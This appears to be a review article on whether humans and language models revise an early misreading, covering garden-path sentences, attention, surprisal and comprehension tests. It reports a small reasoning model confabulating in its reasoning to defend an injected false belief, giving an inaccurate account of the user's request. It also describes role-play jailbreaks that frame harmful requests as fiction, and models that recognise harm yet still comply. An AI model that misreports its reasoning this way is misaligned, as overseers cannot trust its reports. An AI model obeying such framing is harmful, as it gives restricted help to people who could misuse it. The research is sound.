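# Can language models revise an early reading of a prompt when it was framed to mislead them?

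## Early readings, later evidence and how a model processes a prompt

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a garden-path sentence, which means that it is grammatical but its opening leads readers to an interpretation that later words rule out. Psycholinguists have used such sentences since the 1970s to study how people settle on a meaning before they have read the whole sentence. Large language models also process text in order. Researchers now study whether a model's early reading of a prompt still affects its output after later text contradicts that reading, and what happens when someone writes the opening to mislead the model.

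### A sentence that needs a second reading

*Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) uses the deer sentence as its recurring example. "While the man hunted" opens a subordinate clause, and "hunted" can take an object or do without one. When most readers reach "the deer", they take it as the thing the man hunted. Psycholinguists disagree about why. On one account, readers attach new words to the current clause whenever the grammar allows it. On another, they weigh several cues at once, and here the cues agree, because "hunt" probably has an object more often than not and no comma closes the clause. On both accounts, the reader makes an early commitment, settling on a man hunting a deer before reaching the text that would decide between the readings.

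The next word, "ran", needs a subject, and the only candidate is "the deer", which the first reading has already made the object of "hunted". So "ran" is the disambiguation point, the word at which the first reading becomes untenable. Reanalysis means replacing that reading with one that fits the whole text. Here, "the deer" has to become the subject of "ran", and "hunted" has to lose its object, which leaves unstated what the man hunts. A reader who makes only the first of these changes ends up with a deer that runs into the woods while the man hunts it. That scene is plausible, but the grammar doesn't support it. Human readers often make this error, which is called a lingering misreading.

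The example sentence doesn't deny that the man was hunting the deer. Someone who answers yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?" may have kept the first reading, or may be guessing that a man who hunts near a deer is hunting the deer. Christianson and colleagues therefore compared the sentence with a control, "While the man hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", in which the pheasant is the object of "hunted", so the deer can't be. Only the extra yes answers for the garden-path version count as evidence of a lingering misreading. Experiments on models need the same kind of control, since a model can also give the answer that fits the early reading for an unrelated reason.

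### The same shape in a prompt

Suppose someone sends a chatbot this message: "I run a small bakery. My starter has been sluggish all week, worst on cold mornings, and I need it going by five tomorrow. The garage can replace it on Thursday, but the van has to do its round before then. What can I try tonight?"

The first sentence is a frame, the opening part of a prompt or conversation that suggests what kind of situation this is and how to read the rest. In a bakery, a starter is a jar of fermenting flour and water, which would be sluggish on a cold morning. The disambiguation point is the line about the garage, which shows that the starter is the motor that cranks the van's engine and that advice about rye flour is useless. The opening was still true, since the writer does run a bakery.

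A frame can also be a role, a story, a metaphor or a first guess, and later text can contradict it explicitly or only by implication. In an example from *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026), one sentence puts a meeting on Thursday and the next, beginning with the word "Correction", moves it to Monday. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who talks about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The early statement was true but no longer holds, and the later one never mentions cycling. An explicit correction states what to drop, but a model has to infer it from "ran", the garage or the broken leg.

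### What a causal model does with the text

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model then computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state. Nearly all the models behind today's chatbots are causal, which means they process each token using only that token and the ones before it.

Information moves between positions through attention. At each layer the model derives three vectors from every token's state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the token at position $t$, attention then computes

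$$\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}\right)v_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. This is a weighted average of the values at positions 1 to $t$, and the better the key at position $s$ matches the query at $t$, the more weight position $s$ gets. The sum stops at $t$, so nothing later can enter. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, stress a further consequence: a token's key and value hold only the context that preceded it, and they stay fixed however much text follows. (They give garden-path sentences as an illustration of the cost, and propose a different design that updates the keys of earlier tokens as the text unfolds. Standard models don't do this.)

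So when the model reaches "ran", it has already computed the states of "the deer" using only "While the man hunted the deer", and "ran" cannot alter them. As Ding notes, they are identical to the states of the same words in "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer is the prey. Likewise, in the bakery message, the states at "starter" come from text that mentions a bakery but no van.

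Any revision must therefore happen at later positions. The state at "ran" and the states after it can encode the repaired reading, but the old states remain available to every token that follows, and the architecture alone doesn't determine whether those tokens will draw on the old states or the new ones. In Ding's experiments, the old states keep some influence. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) contrasts this with a symbolic reasoning program, which removes a withdrawn premise and derives its conclusions again from what is left. A language model still has the withdrawn premise in its context and has to suppress its use, and nothing guarantees that it reassesses what is left.

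A fixed hidden state can still carry evidence for several readings, so it is not necessarily committed to one. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that language models maintain more than one parse of a sentence at once. Early commitment is probably a matter of degree, and its extent has to be measured in each case.

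A person who stumbles over "ran" can also look back at "hunted" and read it again. The nearest equivalent for a causal model is to receive the text twice. *PARTREP* (2026) describes how repeating a prompt gives every token a later copy that can attend to the whole original, but doubles the memory for stored keys and values and quadruples the attention computation. A reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, also adds later positions where the model can revise its reading.

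### Surprisal

The usual measure of how far a word departs from a model's predictions is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word in its context:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_i)=-\log_2 p(w_i\mid w_1\dots w_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose a model gives "ran" a probability of 1/8 after "While the man hunted, the deer" and 1/128 when the comma is left out. The surprisals are 3 bits and 7 bits. Leaving out the comma makes "ran" sixteen times less probable, which raises its surprisal by 4 bits.

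Four bits is a realistic figure. Timkey and colleagues quote it for GPT-2, a 2019 model, on sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef". At the point where the ambiguity is resolved, surprisal is on average about 4 bits higher than in a version with "who was" before "fed". People slow down at the same point, but by far more than a 4-bit difference would predict.

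Surprisal has a limit that matters for everything that follows, and a decomposition makes it visible. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, credit it to Vigly and colleagues. Write $Y$ for the possible structures of the sentence and $c$ for the words that come before $w_i$. Then

$$\text{surprisal}(w_i)=D_{KL}\big(p(Y\mid c,w_i)\,\|\,p(Y\mid c)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(w_i\mid Y,c)\big]$$

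where the average in the second term runs over the structures as the model weighs them after the word. The first term measures how far the word shifts the probabilities of the different structures. The second measures how unlikely the word still is once that shift has happened. "The dog chased the table" ends on a much odder word than "The dog chased the cat", yet the two endings call for about the same change of structure. High surprisal at a disambiguation point therefore shows that the word was improbable. It doesn't show that the model gave up its first reading.

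### Refusal and jailbreaks

Developers use safety training to teach chatbots to avoid certain behaviour, such as helping someone commit a crime. A refusal is a response that declines a request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give help it would normally refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who wants an on-topic answer to a restricted request $P$ and submits a modified prompt $P'$ to get it. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

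Some jailbreaks disguise a harmful request, but the role-play jailbreaks studied in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) leave it readable and surround it with a persona, a scenario and a set of task instructions. These prompts resemble garden-path sentences because the opening suggests harmless fiction and the request ought to overturn that impression.

The comparison is inexact because grammar rules out the deer as the object of "hunted", whereas no rule stops a request inside a story from being part of the story. The fiction may be genuine, but it doesn't follow that a full answer does no harm. A model has to work that out from knowledge of the world, because no single word forces that conclusion.

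### Three failures that look alike from outside

If the chatbot tells the baker to feed the starter and keep it somewhere warm, the reply is wrong, but the reply alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have missed the contradiction, so that the line about the garage made no difference to how it processed the starter. It may have noticed the contradiction without changing its reading: the reply wishes the baker luck with the van and carries on about dough. Or the reading may have changed while the response did not. Asked what the starter is, the model answers that it is an engine part, and its advice is still about flour. ("Notice" implies nothing about awareness here. It means that the later line makes a measurable difference to the model's states or output.)

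| Failure | Does the later line change the model's predictions, or draw a comment? | Does a direct question get the later reading? | Does the response fit the later reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction missed | no | no | no |
| Noticed, reading unchanged | yes | no | no |
| Reading changed, response unchanged | yes | yes | no |

These observations can mislead. If surprisal at the disambiguation point is no higher than in a control, the model may have missed the conflict, or it may have kept the right reading available from the start. Asking the model directly can also mislead, because the question can cause the revision it is meant to detect. It is safer to ask in a separate run.

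Chao and colleagues did this with 400 everyday scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date. In three independent runs, they asked the model directly whether the old state still held, made a request that assumed it did, and made an ordinary request whose right answer depended on the change. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as the user's home city, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92% of the direct questions and 71% of the ordinary requests. So in at least 21% of those scenarios, the model could report the change but didn't act on it, which is the gap between reading and response. The smaller Qwen3.5-27B passed 76% and 39%. Both models did worst on requests that assumed the old state still held, where Gemini passed 30% and Qwen 4%.

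Those scores are from May 2026, and systems have improved since. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) reports a score of 0.736 on a strict version of the test with an added step that repairs the draft response, up from 0.686 without it. The largest gains were on the ordinary requests.

The table also omits a case that looks like success. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), the experimenters planted a false belief in a small reasoning model about what the user had asked for. When a later message named the true request, the model gave the right output, but in its written reasoning it kept the false history and treated the correction as the user's change of mind. Each published example is a single sample, so the examples are weak evidence of how often this happens. They show, however, that a correct response doesn't prove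 the model corrected its early reading.

With harmful requests, researchers can look for the same separation inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer begins. Harmful instructions that the model went on to obey clustered with other harmful instructions at the first position, but with accepted instructions at the second. In these cases the model recognizes the harm but still complies, so the failure occurs somewhere between recognition and response. Chowdhury and colleagues find a similar pattern for role-play prompts at much the same two positions. The pattern may not hold for every attack, since *HARC* (2026) describes jailbreaks as suppressing both the harmfulness and refusal signals before generation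 starts.

Researchers disagree about why such prompts work. One explanation is persistence, meaning that the first reading keeps shaping the response, as in the example of the hunted deer. Wei and colleagues proposed two others: that training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse harm and overrides it, or that the input is so unlike anything in safety training that it doesn't trigger the learned refusal. Only persistence predicts, without further assumptions, that a frame should have more effect before the request than after it.

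## Experiments on human readers

Much of the evidence that people settle on a reading early comes from timing. In *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, Frazier and Rayner (1982) recorded the eye movements of 16 students who read sentences such as "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a very short distance to him". "A mile" looks like the object of "jogs" until the reader reaches "seems", which needs a subject. In the control, "Since Jay always jogs a mile this seems like a short distance to him", "a mile" is the object of "jogs". None of the sentences had commas, which would have shown where the first clause ended.

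Competing accounts predict slowdowns at different points. If readers work out both uses of "a mile" at once, they should slow down on that phrase in both versions. If they postpone the choice, they should slow down just after the phrase, also in both versions. If they commit to the object reading, they should slow down only at "seems", where that reading fails.

The students slowed down where the object reading failed. When the phrase was longer ("a mile and a half"), they spent 102 milliseconds per letter on the next two words, compared with 63 in the control. Their first fixation on those words averaged 301 milliseconds, up from 236 for the fixation before it, so they had difficulty almost at once. On a first pass, they spent no longer on the ambiguous phrase than on the words before it. These results count against the simplest parallel account, as Frazier and Rayner acknowledged, but not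 against one in which readers hold several readings and favour one of them.

A slowdown is only indirect evidence of a wrong reading, because readers might leave the ambiguous phrase unattached and struggle later, when two uses of it compete. Fujita (2021), in *On the parsing of garden-path sentences*, used a pronoun to test how readers interpreted the phrase before they reached the difficult part of the sentence. Eighty people read sentences that began "John saw the girl after washing himself in the bathroom took some time". A reader who takes "the girl" as the person John saw will assume that John did the washing, so "himself" causes no difficulty. A reader who expects "the girl" to be the subject of a later clause should find that "himself" clashes with it. Adding "that" after "saw" forces the clause reading, and readers of that version slowed down just after "himself", compared with a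 version that had "the boy" instead of "the girl". Without "that", Fujita found no sign of a clash. Readers had therefore already committed to the object reading and were using it to interpret other words.

Frazier and Rayner also tracked how readers recovered. About half of all backward eye movements landed on the ambiguous phrase, and nobody retraced the sentence word by word. Some readers made one or two long fixations and read on, apparently repairing the sentence without looking at the phrase again. Others, notably three students, read slowly to the end and then started over.

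### Holding the wrong reading for longer

Ferreira and Henderson (1991), in *Recovery from Misanalyses of Garden-Path Sentences*, showed 18 students one word every quarter of a second and asked whether each sentence was grammatical. The students accepted sentences like "After the Martians invaded the town was evacuated" 69% of the time, but ones like "After the Martians invaded the town that the city bordered was evacuated" only 18% of the time. Extra length also lowered acceptance when "the town" really was the object and a new subject, "the people", came before the final verb, but only from 82% to 64%.

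In later experiments in the same paper, extra adjectives before the noun did little harm, whereas a phrase or clause after it made repair much harder. Ferreira and Henderson concluded that readers assign "the town" its role as the thing invaded when they reach the noun, and that the role becomes harder to reassign as more words follow.

Tabor and Hutchins (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Sentence Processing*, built a model in which a wrong link between a verb and its object automatically strengthens while the reader waits for evidence against it. They call this "digging in". It happens because a link strengthens in proportion to its current strength, the activity of the sentence fragments it joins and how well their features match. To test the model, they had 48 students read sentences such as "As the author wrote the book grew" one word at a time. Adding "describing Babylon" after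 "book" slowed reading of "grew" more than it did in control sentences where the author wrote an essay.

They discussed a weakness in their evidence. "Grew" was always the last word, and people often pause at the end of a sentence to make sense of the whole. In *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*, Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) tested whether this pause explained the result. They used sentences like "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy for hiring changed", with and without "for hiring", and with and without more words after "changed". In one experiment, which kept data from 167 readers, people chose each next word from a pair, a method that ties difficulty closely to the word that causes it. The other kept data from 225 readers and used ordinary self-paced reading.

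Both experiments produced clear garden-path effects, but neither produced a reliable length effect. The longer version tended to be harder when "changed" ended the sentence and slightly easier when the sentence continued. Holding the wrong reading for longer probably doesn't slow the repair at the moment the contradiction arrives. The 1991 result, by contrast, concerns whether readers accept the sentence in the end. Length also affects what they take the sentence to mean.

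### What readers believe afterwards

Christianson and colleagues measured those beliefs with yes-or-no questions. The correct answer to each question in the table is no, and each figure is an average over many similar sentences.

| Example | Question | Control | Yes after garden path | Yes after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" | Did Bill hunt the deer? | Bill hunts a pheasant | 28.6% | 10.7% |
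| The same, with "that was brown and graceful" after "deer" | Did Bill hunt the deer? | Bill hunts a pheasant | 43.7% | 16.3% |
| "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor" | Did Harry chew the steak? | Main clause comes first | 73.3% | 50.8% |
| "While Anna dressed the baby that was small and cute spit up" | Did Anna dress the baby? | Main clause comes first | 65.6% | 12.5% |
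| The same | Did Anna dress the baby? | Comma after "dressed" | 57.3% | 11.5% |

Readers only partly repaired their first reading of the steak sentences. When asked whether the steak fell to the floor, they answered correctly 85% of the time, so they must have made "the steak" the subject of "fell". Yet most said that Harry had chewed it. Each reader answered only one question per sentence, but the two rates together imply that in more than half of cases readers believed both that the steak fell and that Harry chewed it.

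A good part of this is guesswork. Half of the readers said yes even after "The steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor as Harry chewed", which doesn't lead readers to the wrong structure. Christianson and colleagues therefore used verbs like "dress". "Anna dressed", with no object, can only mean that she dressed herself, so a reader who fully corrects the first reading has no grounds to infer that she also dressed the baby. Responses to the control sentences confirm that readers know this. Most of them still said yes after the garden-path version, which is the paper's best evidence that the first reading itself persists.

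Plausibility also affected readers' answers. When the deer "paced in the zoo" instead of running into the woods, readers answered yes 11.1% of the time after the short sentences, about the same as in the control. Readers were also confident in their wrong answers. In the deer experiment, they rated their confidence in wrong answers about the plausible sentences at about 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, close to their ratings for correct answers.

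Christianson and colleagues explained this by saying that readers stop revising an interpretation when it is "good enough". Once readers have taken "the deer" as the subject of "ran", nothing forces them to stop treating it as the object of "hunted" too.

### The old reading beside the new one

A good-enough interpretation could be faulty because readers never build the correct structure, or because they build it but fail to discard the old one. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) used eye tracking to test these two possibilities in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*.

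In the first experiment, 24 students read sentences beginning "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself". Readers may at first take "David's mother" as the object of "telephoned". The gender of "himself" clashes with "David's mother" only if they have corrected this and made her the subject of "grew". Readers spent 454 milliseconds on "himself" in this version and 338 when the sentence was about David's father. With a comma after "telephoned", which prevents the misreading, the times were 464 and 326. The mismatch slowed readers by a similar amount with or without the comma, so they had corrected their reading of the main clause within a few words.

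Fujita objected that a reader whose repair had failed might take the nearest noun as the subject, which would produce the same clash. But when Fujita examined that possibility in another type of garden-path sentence, the evidence again favoured the view that readers had built a correct structure.

The second experiment by Slattery and colleagues tested whether a misreading of one sentence persisted into the next. Twenty-eight people read a sentence that began "While Frank dried off the truck that was dark green was peed on", which at first seems to say that Frank dried off the truck. The next sentence said that Frank "quickly finished drying himself off". Readers spent 341 milliseconds on "himself off" when they first reached it, compared with 301 when the earlier sentence had a comma after "dried off". The difference disappeared (310 against 316) when the truck was replaced with grass, which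 people don't normally dry off. The readers weren't asked whether Frank dried the truck, so a leading question can't have revived the misreading. The effect is small, though, and appeared only in the first-pass measure.

The abandoned structure can also affect what people write. Slattery and colleagues cite a 2006 study by van Gompel and others in which people were more likely to produce the abandoned structure after reading a garden-path sentence. Van Gompel's team left open whether the cause was incomplete repair or a memory of the earlier structure. Other researchers think that mainly the meaning persists. Researchers have since tried a version of the 2006 experiment on language models.

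### What the theories predict

The accounts behind these experiments differ over what happens at the disambiguation point and what remains afterwards.

| Account | At the disambiguation point | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One reading at a time, with repair | Readers slow down if the chosen reading fails | No trace once the repair succeeds |
| Several ranked readings | Readers slow down if a low-ranked reading has to take over | No trace, unless the demoted reading stays active |
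| Self-reinforcing links | Readers slow down more the longer a wrong link has lasted | A strong wrong link may survive |
| Good-enough interpretation | Readers repair what they must and move on | Plausible misreadings persist |
| Surprisal | Readers slow down in proportion to the word's improbability | No separate prediction |

Slattery and colleagues argue that serial and parallel theories both need revising, because both usually assume that a structure stops mattering soon after the text rules it out. They also refine the good-enough account. In their view, readers build the new structure completely but don't finish clearing away the old one.

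Surprisal makes the most exact prediction, because it specifies how much readers slow down as well as where. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, in *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, tested it with 2,000 participants, a much larger scale than earlier work. Their sentences covered seven constructions, including three kinds of garden path with 24 matched sets of each. One example is "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid", which is easy to read with "who were" before "warned". Surprisal values from two types of language model greatly underestimated the difficulty and did not predict which garden paths would be harder than others. Within a construction, surprisal explained only part of the variation between sentences.

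Maina-Kilaas and Levy found the same shortfall with 16 language models from five families. They first measured how much surprisal slowed people down in ordinary sentences, then used that rate to predict the slowdown in garden-path sentences. The predicted slowdown was about a third of the human one in the word-choice task, and less than a fifth in self-paced reading of sentences that continued past the critical word. It was slightly smaller for longer ambiguous phrases, which matches the direction of the human effect.

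The missing time has at least two possible explanations. Readers may carry out a slow repair that surprisal doesn't measure, or the models may give the first reading less probability than people do, so their surprisal rises less when that reading fails. The belief-update measure that Zhou and colleagues propose fits the first explanation. It counts only the part of a word's surprisal that reflects a change in which structures are probable. That part can never exceed the whole, so it can explain a larger slowdown only if one bit of structural change slows readers more than one bit of ordinary surprisal.

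On a noisy-channel account, readers allow for the possibility that the text contains a slip. Adding one word to "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" gives "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", in which the man does hunt the deer. A reader who suspects a missing "it" and answers yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer is making a reasonable guess about what the writer meant. But this account can't fully explain how people read such sentences. Readers in the study by Slattery and colleagues had trouble with "gave himself", which they would not have had if they had silently supplied "he" before "grew worried".

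### From sentences to stories

Sometimes people miss a contradiction altogether. When asked how many animals of each type Moses took on the ark, they often answer "two" and overlook that it was Noah. Christianson and colleagues mention this illusion as related to their own result, but readers of the deer sentence do notice the problem, since they slow down at "ran" and revise part of their reading to give it a subject.

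With longer texts, a frame can affect which details people report without erasing the others from memory. Richard Anderson and James Pichert showed this in 1978 with a story about two boys who skip school and spend the day in a house. Some people read it as if they were burglars and others as if they were home buyers. After writing down what they remembered, some switched to the other perspective and tried again. They then recalled details relevant to the new perspective that they had left out the first time. The study doesn't show how readers revise unprompted, because the experimenters told people to switch and nothing in the story contradicted the first perspective.

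Corrections are a closer parallel to the deer sentence. In an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers could usually recall the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It resembles the case where answers to a direct question reflect the later reading but other responses still follow the earlier one.

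Johnson and Seifert also found that readers relied less on the paint and gas if the correction offered another cause, such as evidence of arson. A correction alone leaves the fire unexplained, and people seem to prefer a discredited explanation to none. Later experiments have repeated both findings. A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections, on average, leave a small part of the misinformation's effect in place.

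The correct reading of the deer sentence doesn't say what the man hunted, which could lead readers to keep assuming it was the deer. But a missing object can't explain the errors on the sentences about Anna. In the correct reading of those, Anna dressed herself, yet most readers still said that she dressed the baby.

### How far the comparison with models goes

People, unlike causal models, can go back to earlier words, but having those words in view made almost no difference to the lingering misreading in Christianson and colleagues' deer experiment. One group saw the words flash up one at a time, and another saw the whole sentence on the screen, though the researchers had a different purpose for comparing them. The whole-sentence group made fewer errors overall, but this included fewer errors on the control sentences. For plausible sentences, the garden path added 22.6 percentage points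 to the yes answers in that group and 21.4 points in the word-by-word group.

That comparison doesn't test deliberate rereading, because the whole-sentence group had instructions not to reread before answering. Frazier and Rayner's students, who could move their eyes freely, often went back to the ambiguous phrase. Someone who suspects a misunderstanding can also reread a whole page with the right idea in mind.

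People quickly lose the exact wording of a sentence but keep its gist. Slattery and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which people with more working memory were more often right that Anna had dressed herself. A model can still attend to every earlier token in its context, so faded wording can't explain why its first reading lingers. The good-enough explanation, which assumes that readers save effort by stopping early, is also hard to apply to models, because a standard causal model runs every token through the same sequence of layers whether or not the sentence needs repair. If models make the same errors as people, they may do so for other reasons.

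These readers also faced no one trying to exploit them. The experimenters wrote sentences that were easy to misread, but the participants were mostly students earning course credit or a small payment, and a wrong answer had little consequence for them. The grammar determined which reading was correct. In the warehouse story, the early report looked like an honest error, and the correction was explicit. Someone who frames a prompt to mislead can choose the opening for its effect, leave out any correction, and try again if the prompt fails. People who suspect manipulation may read more warily, but none of these experiments measured how much that would help.

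## Comprehension tests of language models on garden-path sentences

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model recovers from misreading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". They can measure its surprisal at "ran", which shows whether that word went against the model's predictions. They can also give it the whole sentence and ask "Did the man hunt the deer?" The answer shows which reading the model relies on afterwards.

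### When surprisal and answers disagree

Surprisal and answers to comprehension questions can disagree within a single model. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, fed 24 sentences piece by piece to four older models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. After each piece, they measured the probability the model assigned to "yes" as the answer to a question about the misreading. Surprisal rose modestly at the disambiguation point in all four models, yet none of them switched to "no". When the researchers added a comma after the first verb, LLaMA-2 did switch, although its surprisal still rose at the same place.

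Neither surprisal nor accuracy on comprehension questions measures only whether a model has revised its first reading. Surprisal also rises when a word is unlikely for reasons unrelated to sentence structure, and a model can guess the right answer to a question.

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure the revision itself. They trained a parser that assigns probabilities to whole sentence structures while the upcoming words are hidden, then measured how far the probabilities move from $q$, before a word, to $p$, after it:

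$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_{y}p(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the measure becomes the divergence in the earlier decomposition of surprisal, which can't exceed surprisal. Surprisal is not an upper bound for larger values of $\alpha$, which give more weight to changes among the leading structures. The measure fits human reading times on garden-path sentences better than surprisal does, but it describes a purpose-built parser, and nobody can measure it directly in a chatbot.

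The first reading also leaves traces that answers to questions don't capture. Ding compared models' yes answers with a second trace of the misreading, a tendency to treat nouns in the next sentence as objects too. In the ten models that answered the control questions correctly, sentences that produced more yes answers did not reliably produce a stronger tendency of this kind (correlations from −0.30 to 0.15), even though each measure was consistent when Ding split the data in half.

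### Seven hard structures

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2026), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, asked people and 31 models the same questions about four kinds of garden-path sentence and three other structures that people find hard. Each difficult sentence had a plain counterpart, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted".

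The conditions favoured the models. People saw each word for 400 milliseconds, with a 100-millisecond blank between words, and couldn't go back. They then had five seconds to answer, and late answers counted as wrong. Each person answered one question about one sentence, which kept them from getting used to the task. The models received the sentence and the question together, after a few worked examples that contained none of the seven structures.

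The table shows the percentage of correct answers. OpenAI's reasoning models can't run with reasoning switched off, so the researchers compared them at low and high effort. Each high-effort score is the low-effort score plus the reported gain.

| Hard sentence | Question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, plain version | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" | Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
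| "The complex houses married soldiers" | Are there complex houses? | 18.5 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| "The policeman saw the lights were off" | Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
| "The chef hired last month worked overtime" | Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7 | 65 | 98 | 94 |
| "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" | Can you ignore head injuries? | 28.0 | 83 | 94 | 82 |
| "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" | Who did the student like? | 32.3 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
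| "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" | Did the barber climb the mountain? | 36.9 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the four garden-path types and 93.7% on the other three structures. People averaged 25.8% and 32.4%, respectively. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would give about 50%, so a score of 13% or 32% means people or models mostly chose the wrong reading, or people ran out of time.

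Because of the time limit, the human percentages are a poor measure of how well people understand such sentences on a page. The limit may matter less for the difference between the garden-path and plain versions. In Christianson and colleagues' deer experiment, the garden-path version led to about as many extra wrong answers when readers could see the whole sentence as when the words appeared briefly one at a time.

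### How much of the error comes from the garden path

GPT-5 at low effort scored 32% on the deer sentences and 27% on their plain versions. Its errors were just as common without the garden path, so the garden path can't explain them. The same is largely true of people, who scored 13.3% on the deer sentences and 19.1% on the plain versions. Across all four garden-path types, GPT-5 erred about two thirds as often on the plain versions as on the garden-path versions.

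The questions are probably to blame. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), an earlier study that supplied the deer-type sentences, acknowledges that the accurate answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "Not necessarily", but counts "yes" as wrong and "no" as right. The question about the policeman has a similar problem, since someone who saw that the lights were off has arguably seen the lights. The sentences about the chef and the complex are less affected by this problem. On those two types, GPT-5 scored 33 and 35 points lower on the garden-path version than on the plain one, which is good evidence of a real misreading.

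Another possible control, besides reordering the clauses, is to add a comma after "hunted", as Ding did. The comma keeps every word in place and leaves a reader just as free to guess what the man was hunting. The open models in that study answered yes much more often without the comma, and more so when the ambiguous phrase was longer. So the deer question can detect a lingering misreading, at least in those models.

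The earlier study by Amouyal and colleagues separated three possible sources of difficulty. Readers may fail to repair the syntax. They may connect any noun to any verb if the combination is plausible. Or they may look for an object because "hunted" implies one, as "washed" does not when it means that someone washed himself. The researchers varied each factor:

- **Syntax:** They compared garden-path sentences with versions in which the main clause came first.
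- **Plausibility:** They replaced "the deer" with "the child", which people are unlikely to think the man hunted.
- **Verb type:** They used sentences such as "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", where "no" is the right answer, because the boy washed himself.

All three factors mattered for people. Plausibility had a larger effect than syntax, and syntax made the most difference with verbs like "washed". For the deer-type sentences with a plausible object, the effect of syntax fell just short of statistical significance. How often a verb normally takes an object predicted very little. The same conditions were hard for many models, particularly the larger and stronger ones. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78% across all conditions. Asking models to reason step by step before answering made no significant difference.

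Amouyal and colleagues also asked the models to split each sentence in two, which avoids a leading question. A correct response is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly every model split the sentence correctly more than 90% of the time when the main clause came first, but all did worse on garden-path sentences. Since the models could split the plain versions, the drop is stronger evidence of a misreading than the yes-or-no answers are. The task is also closer to ordinary use, because the model has to write something that depends on its reading.

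### Discarding a reading and holding one in memory

In the seven-structure study, Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that GPT-5 does so much better on the three other structures because they mostly strain working memory, of which models have more than people. A garden-path sentence instead requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. They leave testing this conjecture to future work, but their figures allow a rough test.

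Subtracting the results for the plain versions removes errors unrelated to the structure. After this subtraction, GPT-5 at low effort loses about 18 points on garden-path sentences and about 3 on the others, as the conjecture predicts. But almost all of the 18 points come from the sentences about the chef and the complex. The deer sentences, the standard example of a reading that has to be given up, contribute nothing. The pattern also varies between model families. The 11-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama model scored higher on garden-path sentences (65.7%) than on the rest (54.3%).

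The other structures may not test a model's memory very hard either. "Who did the student like?" is about the innermost clause, so a model can find the answer in the neighbouring words "the teacher that the student liked" without keeping track of who called whom or who sat.

A separate experiment suggests that doing arithmetic while reading can push models towards plausible misreadings. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, inserted sums between the words of sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". In one condition the model had to ignore the sums, and in another it had to solve them before answering a question about the sentence. Solving them lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini more on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, though the effect was small in o3-mini and o4-mini,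 which stayed near 100%. Four other models did about as badly when ignoring the sums as when solving them, so the inserted text may have caused their errors rather than the work of solving the sums.

None of those sentences was a garden path, but garden-path sentences usually have a plausible misreading, so a model under load might fall back on it more often. That would make it harder to tell whether the model had discarded the misreading or still remembered it. "Discarding" is also a loose term here, because a causal model can only reduce the influence of its earlier states. The patching experiments in the next section test whether it does.

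### Reasoning effort

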